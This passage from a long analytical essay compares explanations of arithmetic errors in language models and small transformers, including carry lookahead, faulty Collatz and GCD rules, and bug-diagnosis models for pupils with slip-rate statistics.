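Holding the number of close carries at 15 also hides any change in p with length, and the accuracy cliffs that Hou and colleagues found in addition tasks suggest that p may change. One could check this by using the p fitted at 15 close carries to predict accuracy at 5 or 10. The accuracy cliff for Gemini 2.5 Pro may have little to do with carries, though, since Hou and colleagues counted wrong answers of every kind and most of this model's errors come from misaligning numbers.

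### Looking one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose a rival explanation, that a model takes account of only one column to the right of the digit it is writing. That column is nearly always enough to determine the carry. If its two digits add up to 8 or less, it cannot carry, even if it receives a carry itself. If they add up to 10 or more, it always carries. If they add up to 9, it carries only if it receives a carry, so one column is not enough. For this reason, *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which also tests networks on addition, measures the length of a carry chain by the longest run of columns whose digits add up to 9.

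Baeumel and colleagues assume that when a 9 appears, the model carries at random, with a probability of one half. They tested this with sets of 100 three-digit additions on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which output one digit at a time. The table shows how often the hundreds digit was right.

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
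| 8 or less | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 or more | Not needed | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |

Errors were common only where the tens digits added up to 9, as predicted. Linear probes gave further support. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, the probes identified the answer's tens digit much better than its units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time at every layer. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

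Llama-3-8B had no trouble with these three-digit sums, because it writes the whole answer as a single token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens. It got the thousands digit right much less often when a carry from the tens had to pass through the hundreds. The explanation also predicts that adding more numbers will be harder, since larger carries leave more column totals undecided. The predicted accuracy of the first digit falls from 97.4% for two numbers to 88% for four and 54% for eleven, and the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma fell roughly as predicted.

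The close match for two numbers is partly a coincidence. The figure of 97.4% treats the 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so guessing should cause errors in 5% of random problems, not 2.6%. In three of four tests, the models scored between 97.1% and 98.0%, above the resulting 95%, because they were wrong on only 14–29% of the pairs that add up to 9, not half.

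The table also rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which a model has no information about the units when it writes the hundreds digit and adds a carry on some fraction of the nines. Such a model would be right on that fraction of the problems with a carry and wrong on the same fraction of those without one, so its two accuracies for nines would add up to 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma, which is too far above 100% to be chance with 100 problems per set. Both models must have used some information about the units. The probes do not contradict this, because a model could represent roughly how large the units total is without representing the exact digit it produces.

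### Sums that would separate the explanations

Wen and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's carry errors to a noisy estimate of the carry potential Φ, which depends on the digits to the right, and the errors occur when Φ is near a whole number. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with noise levels σ of about 0.05 and 0.07.

When two numbers are added, Φ lies between 0.9 and 1 if the correct column total is 9, and between 1 and 1.1 if it is 10. This holds whether the digits alone add up to the total or add up to 8 or 9 and receive a carry. One-column lookahead leaves the carry undetermined only if the digits add up to 9, but noise near the threshold can cause errors in all four cases.

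The following sums, derived from the two accounts, would test this. Neither group reports splitting its close carries this way. The last column uses σ = 0.05.

| Sum | Tens digits | Carry from the units | Φ | One-column lookahead | Error rate from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 + 144 = 398 | 9 | No | 0.98 | Has to guess | 34% |
| 249 + 149 = 398 | 8 | Yes | 0.98 | Knows there is no carry | 34% |
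| 256 + 146 = 402 | 9 | Yes | 1.02 | Has to guess | 34% |
| 251 + 151 = 402 | 10 | No | 1.02 | Knows there is a carry | 34% |

The two sums in each pair have the same answer and the same hundreds digits. If the model makes errors on the first sum but hardly any on the second, it relies on the digits of the next column. Similar error rates on both would favour a noisy estimate of Φ. This comparison does not depend on the exact value of σ, which is useful because the value for sums of two numbers is uncertain. Wen and colleagues measured σ on sums of three numbers and found that it rises to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five, so it may be below 0.05 for two.

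The comparison has to hold Φ fixed, as the pairs in the table do, because noise also produces more errors when the digits add up to 9. Sorting random problems by the origin of the 9 or 10 would therefore not be enough. The digits to the right of a column form two random numbers, and their sum is most often close to the smallest value that produces a carry. If the column's own digits add up to 9, that puts Φ close to 1. If they add up to 8 and receive a carry, Φ is more often near 0.9, and if they add up to 10 without one, it is more often near 1.1. Over long random problems with σ = 0.05, the error rate would be about 28% for columns whose digits add up to 9 and 12% for the other close carries. With σ = 0.01, the rates would be 7.5% and 0.5%, so an accurate model would make nearly all its close carry errors in columns whose digits add up to 9, even if it had no limit on how far it looked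 ahead.

A second comparison uses 251 + 140 and 254 + 145. In both sums, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units do not carry, so a model with one-column lookahead has to guess. Φ is 0.91 in the first sum and 0.99 in the second. With σ = 0.05, the noisy estimate gives an error rate of 4% for the first and 42% for the second.

The sets from Baeumel and colleagues weakly favour lookahead. If their digits were random, the tens digits added up to 8 in about 20 of the 100 sums in the set with a carry from the units and no nines, and to 10 in about 20 sums in the set with a direct carry. With σ = 0.05, noise should have caused about four errors per model across the two sets, but Mistral made none and Gemma made two. These numbers are small, and the noise level comes from different models.

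Both explanations could also be partly right. A model might read the next column accurately but estimate the columns beyond it only roughly. It would then be reliable on eights and tens but would still make more errors on nines as Φ approached 1.

### Fixed triggers that look like coin tosses

Researchers had linked carries to errors before these two explanations appeared. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. One network got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures involved at least three carries, including two in a row, and further carries made no difference. The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the two highest places.

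These findings fit a problem with carry chains, but more than 98% of random 20-digit sums contain two carries in a row, so nearly all failures would contain them whatever the cause. Counting consecutive carries also mixes two kinds of column. A column with 7 and 8 always carries, while a column with 4 and 5 carries only if it receives a carry, so only the second kind requires looking at the columns to its right.

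*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a small network with a more specific fault. The network works out each digit of the answer separately. It can handle a column that sums to 9 if the column to its right produces a carry by itself, but it has trouble if that column also sums to 9 and the carry comes from further right.

Such a fault could pass the test Bie and colleagues used, just as a bug with a randomly occurring trigger can match the accuracy curve of independent slips. Suppose a network always misses the carry when two neighbouring columns both add to 9 and a carry arrives from the right. This happens at 0.5% of columns, or about 2.6% of close carries. The network would get about two thirds of problems with 15 close carries right, and its first errors would be spread almost evenly over the first 14. It would never fail at the fifteenth, because the trigger always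 includes another close carry to the right. The coin model would fit well except at the last close carry, where several real models also made fewer errors than the coin model predicts.

A good fit to the coin model therefore does not rule out a fixed trigger or distinguish lookahead from noise. Slightly more than half of all close carries have digits that add to 9, so a network that fails on 10% of those and on no others would look like a coin with p of about 0.05.

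Transformers can learn to look more than one column ahead when adding. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports small networks that can solve 555555555 + 444444448, where the carry from the units has to pass through eight nines. In four networks, changing only the deciding carry inside the network changed the answer digit that depended on it and no other. If a language model looks only one column ahead, this is probably because of what it learned, not what its architecture can represent.

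### Running the same sums again

Bie and colleagues analysed only one answer to each problem, so their data cannot show whether a model would repeat an error if it solved the same problem again. Rerunning the sums would answer that question, but it would not distinguish lookahead from noise, because a model that guesses on a 9 could either repeat its errors or vary them. If a 9 leaves the two possible digits equally probable, sampling will switch between them from run to run, but greedy decoding will keep choosing the same one.

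Errors that return could still be glitches, which small changes to a problem can expose. Moving 1 from a digit in the top number to the digit below it is an easy way to change an addition problem without altering the steps. For example, 147 + 255 becomes 137 + 265. The answer, column totals, carries and Φ all stay the same. Long numbers have very many such variants.

A fault that depends only on the column totals would cause the same error in every variant, whereas noise near the threshold would cause errors in only some variants, and in a larger share of them as Φ approached 1.

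## Wrong answers that a faulty procedure predicts

Researchers cannot use the wrong digit in a carry error to tell lookahead from noise, because both make it off by exactly one. Other faults produce more distinctive wrong answers. If a model misaligns two numbers before adding them, a researcher can calculate the resulting sum in advance, and Smaller-From-Larger always turns 63 − 29 into 46.

Matching the wrong answers is stronger evidence of a faulty procedure than predicting which problems fail. Someone who tries enough input features will find one that separates failures from successes by luck, but will rarely match the wrong answers that way. If slips were spread evenly over the other 89 two-digit numbers, a slip on 63 − 29 would give 46 one time in 89. With twelve-digit answers, an accidental match would hardly ever occur. But real slips aren't spread evenly, and some give the same answer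 as a bug would. For example, forgetting just once to reduce the 6 after borrowing gives 44. A matching answer is therefore evidence of a bug only to the extent that slips would rarely produce it.

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) reports matches of this kind in small transformers trained on a function from number theory.

### The long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number n. The next number is (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd and n/2 if n is even. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number and consists of two loops. The first applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd again. The first loop runs k times and the second runs k' times.

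For 27, the first operation gives (3 × 27 + 1)/2 = 41, which is odd, and the second gives (3 × 41 + 1)/2 = 62, which is even. Halving 62 gives 31, which is odd, so the step ends. Therefore k is 2, k' is 1 and the right answer is 31.

Each operation in the first loop multiplies n + 1 by 3/2 (here 28 becomes 42 and then 63), so

right answer = ((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^(k')

The arithmetic is simple for anyone who knows k and k'. The difficulty is in stopping each loop at the right time.

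Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57. In base 27, for example, 53 has the two digits 1 and 26, because 53 = 1 × 27 + 26. Each network learned from about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion, together with their answers. The researchers tested each one on 100,000 random numbers and counted an answer as right only if every digit was right.

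### Why accuracy comes in steps

Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, and many networks had accuracies close to one of a few levels. Eight networks scored 55–56% and eleven scored 70–71%. Accuracy also jumped from one of these levels to the next during training instead of rising smoothly.

The accuracy levels come from the loop lengths. Half of all odd numbers have k = 1, a quarter have k = 2, and so on, and k' has the same distribution whatever k is. A pair (k, k') therefore occurs with frequency 1/2^(k + k'). The networks learned one pair after another, starting with (1, 1), which covers 25% of inputs. Learning (2, 1) brought accuracy to 37.5%, (1, 2) and (3, 1) brought it to 56%, and (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) brought it to 72%. The networks went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong between one loop length and the next, whereas independent slips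 would make accuracy decline gradually as the loops got longer.

Whether a network succeeds therefore depends on how the input ends in binary (base 2), because the last k + k' + 1 binary digits determine both loop lengths. The first length, k, is the number of 1s at the end. For example, 27 is 11011 in binary, so k = 2. The digits before those 1s determine k'. When k = 1, for instance, the input has the form n = 4m + 1. The first loop turns it into 6m + 2, and one halving gives 3m + 1. The second loop stops there if 3m + 1 is odd, which happens exactly when m is even and n therefore ends in 001. If m is odd, the next binary digit determines whether the loop stops after the second halving. Charton and Narayanan proved the general result for every k.

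The base 11 network got at least 96% of inputs ending in 001 or 1011 right, and less than 1% of the others. Networks with different bases also failed on the same inputs. On one set of 100,000 numbers, the base 15 and base 17 networks were both wrong on 16,955, and exactly one of them was wrong on only 2,048. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 3,200.

### Stopping the second loop too soon

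The right answer to a long Collatz step is always odd. In an odd base, the last digit does not show whether a number is odd or even, so a network that could not distinguish odd from even would give an even number in about half of its wrong answers. In base 27, 88% of the wrong answers were even. Charton and Narayanan explained this by dividing each wrong answer by the right one. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8.

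A network would make this error if it halved too few times. The base 27 network had learned to halve up to three times when k is 1, up to twice when k is 2, and once when k is 3 or 4. If an input needed more halvings, the network answered as if it had stopped at its limit. For example, the first loop turns 53 into 80, and four halvings then give 5, but the base 27 rule stops after three and gives 10.

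| Input | In binary | k | k' | Right answer | Answer under the base 27 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 11011 | 2 | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 53 | 110101 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 35 | 100011 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 23 | 10111 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| 55 | 110111 | 3 | 2 | 47 | 94 |

These small numbers only illustrate the rule, since nearly all the numbers in the experiment were far larger. On test inputs with k up to 4 that needed more halvings than the network could handle, 99% of its answers were the right answer multiplied by a power of two.

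The rule also implies how common such errors should be. The limits for each k determine which pairs (k, k') a network gets right and which it turns into power-of-two errors. Adding up the frequencies of those pairs gives the percentages below.

| Base | Most halvings learned for k = 1, 2, 3, … | Accuracy under the rule | Measured accuracy | Power-of-two errors under the rule | Measured power-of-two errors |
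|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| 19 | 2, 1, 1 | 56.3% | 55.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 27 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| 9 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 82.8% | 82.6% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

Power-of-two errors make up only a third of all errors in base 3 but nearly four fifths in base 9. The rule accounts for both shares, because the base 3 network had learned only k = 1 and half of all inputs have a larger k.

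### Less exact matches

Charton and Narayanan use the term *hard errors* for errors on inputs whose k is larger than any the network has learned. In 92% of the hard errors in base 27 and 82% in base 26, the network answered as if k were the largest value it had learned and k' were 1.

These answers can only be approximate, because the rule requires halving an odd number. The number 31 has k = 5, and the correct sequence is 31, 47, 71, 107, 161, 242, 121. The base 27 rule stops the first loop after four operations, at 161, and halves once to get 80.5, which is about two thirds of the right answer. A network that rounds such results up or down roughly at random would give an even number half the time, and in odd bases about half of the hard errors were even.

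In even bases the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the networks nearly always ended their answers with an odd digit, as every training example did. This prevented most exact power-of-two errors. The base 26 network made 10,675 errors, of which only 328 were exact multiples, but another 6,004 were within 0.1% of one. In four fifths of these, the difference was 1, 13 (half the base) or 169 (13 squared). In about 2,300 other errors, the answer was one digit short, which made it about 26 times too small.

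The most accurate networks made a different kind of error. The base 24 network was wrong on 243 of 100,000 numbers, and 93% of its wrong answers were within 3% of the right one. In one case the right answer had the base 24 digits 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1, and the network wrote 8, 8 in place of 3, 20. According to slides for Charton's talk in *Mathematical Discovery*, 210 of the 243 errors had k of at least 8. The network got every input with k above 10 wrong.

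For these errors, researchers can predict which inputs will fail but not what the network will output. Networks with different bases also gave different wrong answers to the same inputs. The errors resemble the fourth-digit errors in *Tokenization counts*, which always fell in the same place but produced haphazard digits. A step that becomes unreliable when the first loop is long would fit the errors here about as well as a definite bug would.

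### Three rules for common divisors

An earlier study had found wrong answers that follow even simpler rules. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both, so for 160 and 120 it is 40. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to find it for random pairs of numbers up to a million. Three rules describe nearly all their answers:

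1. The network gives the same answer to every pair with the same greatest common divisor.
2. The answer is right only if the greatest common divisor is 1 or a product of primes that divide the base.
3. Otherwise, the answer is the largest number the network has learned that divides the greatest common divisor.

The primes that divide 10 are 2 and 5, so the final digits of a decimal number show whether 2, 4, 5 or 10 divides it, but not whether 3 or 7 does. A network that uses base 10 therefore answers 10 when the true answer is 30, 5 when it is 15, and 1 when it is 21. A network that uses base 2 can test only for powers of two, so it answers 2 instead of 30 and 1 instead of 15.

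The rules also predict overall accuracy, because two random numbers have greatest common divisor d with probability 6/(π²d²). For base 2, adding this up over d = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives 81.1%, and the network scored 81.6%. Charton's formula gives the wrong total for bases with more than one prime factor. It predicts 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, where the networks scored 84.7% and 71.7%. Adding up the probabilities directly gives 84.4% and 71.2%, so the rules fit the results better than the published comparison suggests.

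Making the networks larger did not remove the errors. In base 30, accuracy was about 93% whether the network had 300,000 weights or 714 million. A larger network might make fewer slips, but it would still lack a test for divisibility by 7.

In another experiment, a regular procedure produced wrong answers that look random. Charton trained base 10 networks on examples in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common. A network still treated all pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on as a single group, but its answer for the group kept changing during training. The most common answer at five successive checkpoints was 1, 19, 73, 7 and 13. Overall accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% between the first two checkpoints because the network stopped answering 1. In base 1000, a network at a single checkpoint gave 18 different answers to pairs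 whose greatest common divisor was 1. Widely spread wrong answers therefore do not show that the errors are slips, because a network can still be regular in which problems it treats alike, as it was here.

### Regular in one notation and scattered in another

Under the base 27 rule for Collatz steps, the odd numbers below 64 that come out wrong are 3, 15, 21, 23, 31, 35, 53, 55 and 63. In binary, every failure ends in 00011, 10101, 10111, 11111 or 001111. The pattern is not obvious in decimal, where failures are equally common for every odd final digit over a long range of numbers. A regression on that digit would therefore find nothing, and neither would one on the last digit in base 27, the notation the network reads.

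The wrong answers depend on notation in the same way. If the right answer is 4,817 and the network gives double that, 9,634, every decimal digit is wrong. In binary, the wrong answer is just the right one with a 0 added at the end. A researcher who compared the answers digit by digit in decimal could easily conclude that the network was guessing.

For ordinary sums, comparing decimal digits can reveal the pattern. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested the language model Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers differed from the right total by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, whereas if the model added imprecise quantities, its answers should cluster close to the right total. For a sum such as 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823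 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

This regularity is not evidence of a bug, because we can't use it to predict which digit will be wrong or what will replace it. A noisy algorithm that handles each digit separately would produce the same pattern. Levy and Geva found other evidence that the model stores numbers by digit. Probes trained to read each decimal digit recovered whole numbers 91% of the time, while a probe for the number as a single quantity succeeded less than 1% of the time.

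Changing the notation that the network reads, however, can change the errors themselves. In *Tokenization counts*, adding commas to long numbers, so that GPT-3.5 received 8,302,080 instead of 8302080, raised its accuracy on additions from 75.6% to 97.8%. With commas, the fourth-digit errors disappeared, and 24 of the 25 remaining errors in a larger test were off by one. The greatest-common-divisor networks likewise had different blind spots in different bases. But the Collatz networks learned the same classes of input in every base, which suggests that the classes come from the problem rather than the notation.

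Whether errors show a pattern thus depends on which features researchers try. Charton and Narayanan knew from the mathematics of the task to look at powers of two, an advantage that few researchers have.

### Patterns found after the fact

Charton and Narayanan found their rule by plotting the ratios of wrong to right answers, seeing peaks at values such as 2 and 2/3, and working out which loop lengths would produce them. Anyone who searches a large set of errors for regularities will find some, and the limits in the rule come from the behaviour of each network. The researchers used a new test set at each stage of training, so the inputs were new to the network, but this does not show that they had fixed the rule before seeing the answers.

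This objection applies only weakly to the exact power-of-two errors. The same rule fits all the odd bases, and once the limits are set, the frequencies it predicts are fixed. A related experiment also supports the rule. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks to give only the result of the first loop, the base 13 network answered (3n + 1)/2 for nearly every input, as if k were always 1. Its accuracy was 50.5%, close to the half of all odd numbers for which k = 1.

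The looser categories are easier to doubt, because an error counts as explained if it matches any of several ratios, allowing for rounding or a missing digit. If the list allows powers of 2/3 from 0 to 5, powers of two from 0 to 10, and up to two missing digits, it contains 198 ratios. With a tolerance of 0.1% in either direction, these cover at most about 4% of the range from 1/100 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so chance matches cannot explain why such ratios account for around 80% of the errors in bases like 26. Most base 24 errors were within 3% of the right answer, which is much weaker evidence because it requires only that the first digit or two be nearly right.

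The wrong answers also don't show how the network computes them. A single loop with a limit would give the same answers as a separate formula for each pair of loop lengths, though Charton and Narayanan describe their networks as using separate formulas. They also tested whether the networks first convert the input to binary. Of 108 networks trained only to convert numbers between bases, only eight reached 98% accuracy, and in each case one base was a multiple of the other. Odd-base networks trained to report only k and k' always answered 1 and 1. Because these networks were trained separately, this evidence is indirect, but it makes it less likely that an odd-base network writes the number in binary and counts digits.

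All of this evidence comes from small networks that learned one exact function from millions of correct examples. A language model learns many ways of doing arithmetic from text and may switch between them, which would make any single rule harder to detect. Results can differ even on a closely related task. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) trained transformers on single Collatz operations, in which an even number becomes n/2 and an odd one 3n + 1. Accuracy was again very high in base 24, at 99.8%, but in binary it reached 56% and then collapsed to zero, though binary had worked well for long steps. Gomezjurado cautions that differences in accuracy between bases partly reflect the length of the answer, since a number up to 10,000 can need 14 digits in binary but at most three in base 32.

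### Predicting answers to new inputs

In a stricter test, researchers would fix the rule for one trained network, including its limits, and write down the exact answer it predicts for each new input before running the network. The most informative inputs need many halvings, because such inputs are rare in random tests and the rule predicts unusual answers for them. For 3,413, the first loop gives 5,120 and ten halvings then give 5. The base 27 rule stops after three halvings and predicts 640, which is 128 times the right answer. Only about 49 of 100,000 random odd numbers have k = 1 and k' = 10, as 3,413 does, but researchers can construct as many as they need.

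The test should count every outcome, including right answers where the rule predicts an error, errors where it predicts a right answer, and wrong answers that differ from the predicted value. A high rate of exact matches would answer the objections about hindsight and flexible categories. Retraining from new seeds would show whether the limits stay the same. Finding out whether language models have similar rules would require a separate test that predicts their errors in advance in the same way.

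## Fitting a procedure and a slip rate to the same answers

The Collatz networks almost always followed their faulty rules, but pupils who follow faulty procedures also make random slips, and other networks may too. To explain a set of answers, a researcher therefore has to choose a procedure and a slip rate together.

Statistical models of test answers usually treat a whole problem as one step, so the slip rate is the chance of a slip on each problem. At a rate of 0.05, 64% of twenty-problem tests contain at least one slip, so the whole-test rule that Brown and VanLehn used would miss nearly two thirds of the pupils with a bug.

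### Matching answers to a library of bugs

Programs that diagnose pupils' errors have to tolerate some slips. Buggy, which John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described in 1978, had a library of 55 bugs and considered about 3,000 pairs of them. As VanLehn explains in *Student Modelling* (1987), the program computed in advance how a pupil with each bug or pair would answer every problem on the test. It then searched for the diagnosis that fitted the pupil's answers with the fewest slips.

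Some pupils had four bugs at once, and preparing answers for every set of four would have meant about nine million combinations. Burton's later program, Debuggy, built its combinations during the diagnosis instead. It started with perhaps ten bugs that each matched some of the pupil's answers, then paired them with each other and with bugs that other bugs easily hide. It kept the pairs that matched best, combined those again, and stopped when the match no longer improved.

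Debuggy had to calculate the answers for each combination because bugs interact. A pupil who thinks that 0 minus any digit is 0 will get 706 for 712 − 56, since borrowing turns the 1 in the tens column into a 0. If the same pupil also has Smaller-From-Larger, the pupil doesn't borrow, so the 1 stays and the answer is 744.

*Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) reports the program's results for 1,013 pupils. It found no errors in 98 tests, slips alone in 198 and a set of bugs in 340. It still could not explain the other 377, mainly because the pupils had made too many slips.

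In a smaller experiment, pupils took two tests on consecutive days, and each problem on one test had a close match on the other. An error on only one of two matching problems was probably a slip. Analysts who compared the matching problems by hand could not explain 11 of the 134 tests, while Debuggy, which analyzed each test separately, could not explain 44. VanLehn still used Debuggy's diagnoses to test his theory, because a human analyst may hope to find the bugs the theory predicts.

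### How slips scatter around a rule

To judge how strongly the answers favour one diagnosis over another, a researcher needs the probability of the answers under each procedure, not just a count of slips. *Bug Distribution and Statistical Pattern Classification* (Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka, 1987) develops a probability model of this kind and applies it to fraction arithmetic.

*Item Response Theory, Latent Classes and Rule Space* (Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka, 1987) calls each procedure a rule and gives it an ideal response pattern, with a 1 for every problem the rule gets right and a 0 for every problem it gets wrong. A pupil's slips are the places where the pupil's pattern differs from the ideal one. In the paper's example, the rule's pattern is 1111000 and the pupil's is 0111001, so the pupil slipped on the first and last problems. The slip on the last problem produced a right answer where the rule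 gives a wrong one.

If slips are independent and have the same probability p on each of n problems, the number of slips s follows a binomial distribution:

P(s slips) = n! / (s! (n − s)!) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

With ten problems and p = 0.05, there is a 60% chance of no slips and a 32% chance of exactly one. Five or more slips occur about once in 16,000 tests. The probability of one particular pattern with s slips is p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), so at this rate each additional slip makes a pattern 19 times less probable. As long as p is the same for every rule and less than one half, the rule that needs the fewest slips also makes the answers most probable, which justifies Buggy's search.

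Slips are more likely on some problems than on others. If problem j has slip probability pⱼ, the probability of a pattern is the product of pⱼ for every problem with a slip and 1 − pⱼ for every problem without one. The number of slips then follows what Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka call a compound binomial distribution.

They estimate each pⱼ from how well pupils of similar overall ability do on the problem. If 70% of such pupils get a problem right, a rule that gives the right answer has a slip probability of 0.3, and a rule that gives a wrong answer has a slip probability of 0.7. This can give strange results, because pupils of similar ability may use quite different procedures, and the estimate treats those differences as slips. In *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* (Tatsuoka, 1987), for example, one rule has a slip probability of 0.61 on a problem for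 which it gives the right answer, so a pupil with this rule is more likely to depart from it than to follow it.

### The Bayes decision rule

To decide between two procedures A and B, Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka use the Bayes decision rule. It chooses A if

P(A) × P(answers | A) > P(B) × P(answers | B)

Here P(A) is the probability, before anyone looks at the answers, that a solver uses procedure A, based on how common the procedure is. P(answers | A) is the probability that a solver with procedure A would give these answers. With more than two candidates, the rule is to choose the one with the largest product P(A) × P(answers | A).

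The rule space model bases this decision on two numbers that summarize each pupil's answers, an estimate of ability and an index of how unusual the pattern of answers is for someone of that ability. Each rule is a point in the plane of these two numbers, and slips scatter the points of pupils using that rule around it. The model assigns each pupil to the rule that most probably produced the pupil's point, given this scatter.

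No other decision rule makes fewer errors on average than the Bayes rule, but it still makes some. With two candidates, the probability of being wrong on a given pattern is proportional to the product for the candidate that was not chosen, so the overall error probability is the sum of the smaller products over all possible patterns. Suppose the candidates are the correct procedure and Smaller-From-Larger, both equally common, and the test has six problems that need borrowing. The rule picks the wrong procedure in 0.12% of cases when the slip rate is 0.05, in 16% when it is 0.3, and in 50%, the same as chance, when it is 0.5.

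### Five failures on six borrowing problems

Suppose a solver does ten subtractions, six of which need borrowing, and gets five of those six wrong and everything else right. A solver using the correct procedure would have slipped five times, while one using Smaller-From-Larger would have slipped only once, on the borrowing problem it got right. How strongly the answers favour Smaller-From-Larger depends on what the researcher assumes about the slip rate.

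| Assumption about slips | Probability under the correct procedure | Probability under Smaller-From-Larger | Ratio in favour of Smaller-From-Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate fixed at 0.05 | 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵ = 0.00000024 | 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.032 | 130,000 |
| Rate fitted to each procedure (0.5 and 0.1) | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 | 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039 | 40 |
| Rate fitted separately to problems with and without borrowing | (5/6)⁵ × 1/6 = 0.067 | 1/6 × (5/6)⁵ = 0.067 | 1 |

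If the slip rate can take any value, the correct procedure becomes far more plausible, because a solver who slips on half of all problems could easily fail five out of ten. If the rate can also differ for borrowing problems, the two procedures explain the answers equally well. A solver who uses the correct procedure and slips on five sixths of borrowing problems gives the same right and wrong answers as one who uses Smaller-From-Larger and slips on one sixth of them. With no restriction on slip rates, any procedure can be made to fit the answers, and a separate rate for every problem would let either procedure fit perfectly.

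A researcher could therefore limit the slip rate in advance, for example by averaging the probability of the answers over a range of rates instead of picking the best-fitting rate. The ratio is about 25 if every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and about 1,500 if the rate cannot be above 0.2.

Problems without borrowing can be used to measure the slip rate, since both procedures get them right. Suppose the solver does twenty more of these and makes no errors. The best single rate for the correct procedure drops from 0.5 to 0.17, and the ratio rises from 40 to about 9,000. This assumes that borrowing problems are not much more prone to slips. Borrowing adds steps, but one or two of them would have to be very unreliable to raise the slip rate from near zero to five sixths.

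Later diagnostic models in educational testing estimate slip rates from many people's answers, so one pupil's errors can hardly change the estimates. The DINA model, for example, gives each problem a slip parameter, the chance that someone with all the necessary skills gets it wrong, and a guess parameter, the chance that someone missing at least one of them gets it right. With a slip parameter of 0.05 and a guess parameter of 0.1 on all six borrowing problems, the answers in the example favour a missing skill by about 200,000 to 1.

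### What the wrong values add

So far the comparison has used only whether each answer was right. Suppose all five wrong answers are exactly what Smaller-From-Larger gives, such as 46 for 63 − 29. A solver that used that procedure without slipping would be certain to give these answers. A solver that used the correct procedure would have had to slip on all five problems, and each slip would have had to produce the same wrong answer as Smaller-From-Larger.

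Let m be the chance that a slip lands on one particular number. Under the correct procedure, five slips must each do this, while under Smaller-From-Larger only one must, the slip that gave the right answer to a borrowing problem. The ratio in favor of Smaller-From-Larger is therefore multiplied by 1/m⁴. If m is 0.1, the ratio of 40 becomes about 400,000, and the tie in the last row of the table becomes 10,000 to 1. Even if half of all slips gave the same answer as the bug, the ratio of 40 would become about 630.

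If none of the five wrong answers matched those Smaller-From-Larger gives, a solver using that procedure would have slipped on all six borrowing problems. With m at 0.1 and the slip rates fitted freely, the answers would then favour the correct procedure by about 8 to 1, even though the solver got the same problems right and wrong as before.

The solver may have borrowed correctly on the one problem with a right answer, which would be a change of procedure and not a slip. A single slip is unlikely to turn 46 into 34, because both digits would have to change. Adding a third candidate, a solver who uses Smaller-From-Larger most of the time and the correct method otherwise, would test this.

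Models that record only whether each answer is right or wrong cannot use any of this evidence. A pupil who borrows but never reduces the next column fails on the same two-column problems as a pupil with Smaller-From-Larger, so the two have the same ideal pattern of right and wrong answers. Debuggy could tell them apart because it compared the answers themselves.

### Large libraries and chance matches

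Fitting a free slip rate makes it too easy to keep a favoured procedure. Searching a large library of bugs creates the opposite danger, because some bug or combination may match errors that were really slips. Debuggy's library contained 104 bugs, which can form 5,356 pairs and about 4.6 million sets of four.

Suppose each diagnosis has a random ideal pattern of right and wrong answers on a twenty-problem test, and a coin toss decides whether a pupil gets each problem right. The pupil's pattern has a 0.2% chance of being within one slip of at least one of the 104 single bugs. The chance rises to about 10% when pairs are included, and a match is almost certain with sets of up to four bugs. Real bugs resemble one another, so they cover fewer patterns than random ones would. Requiring the digits to match also makes coincidences much rarer, but the risk still grows with the size of the library.

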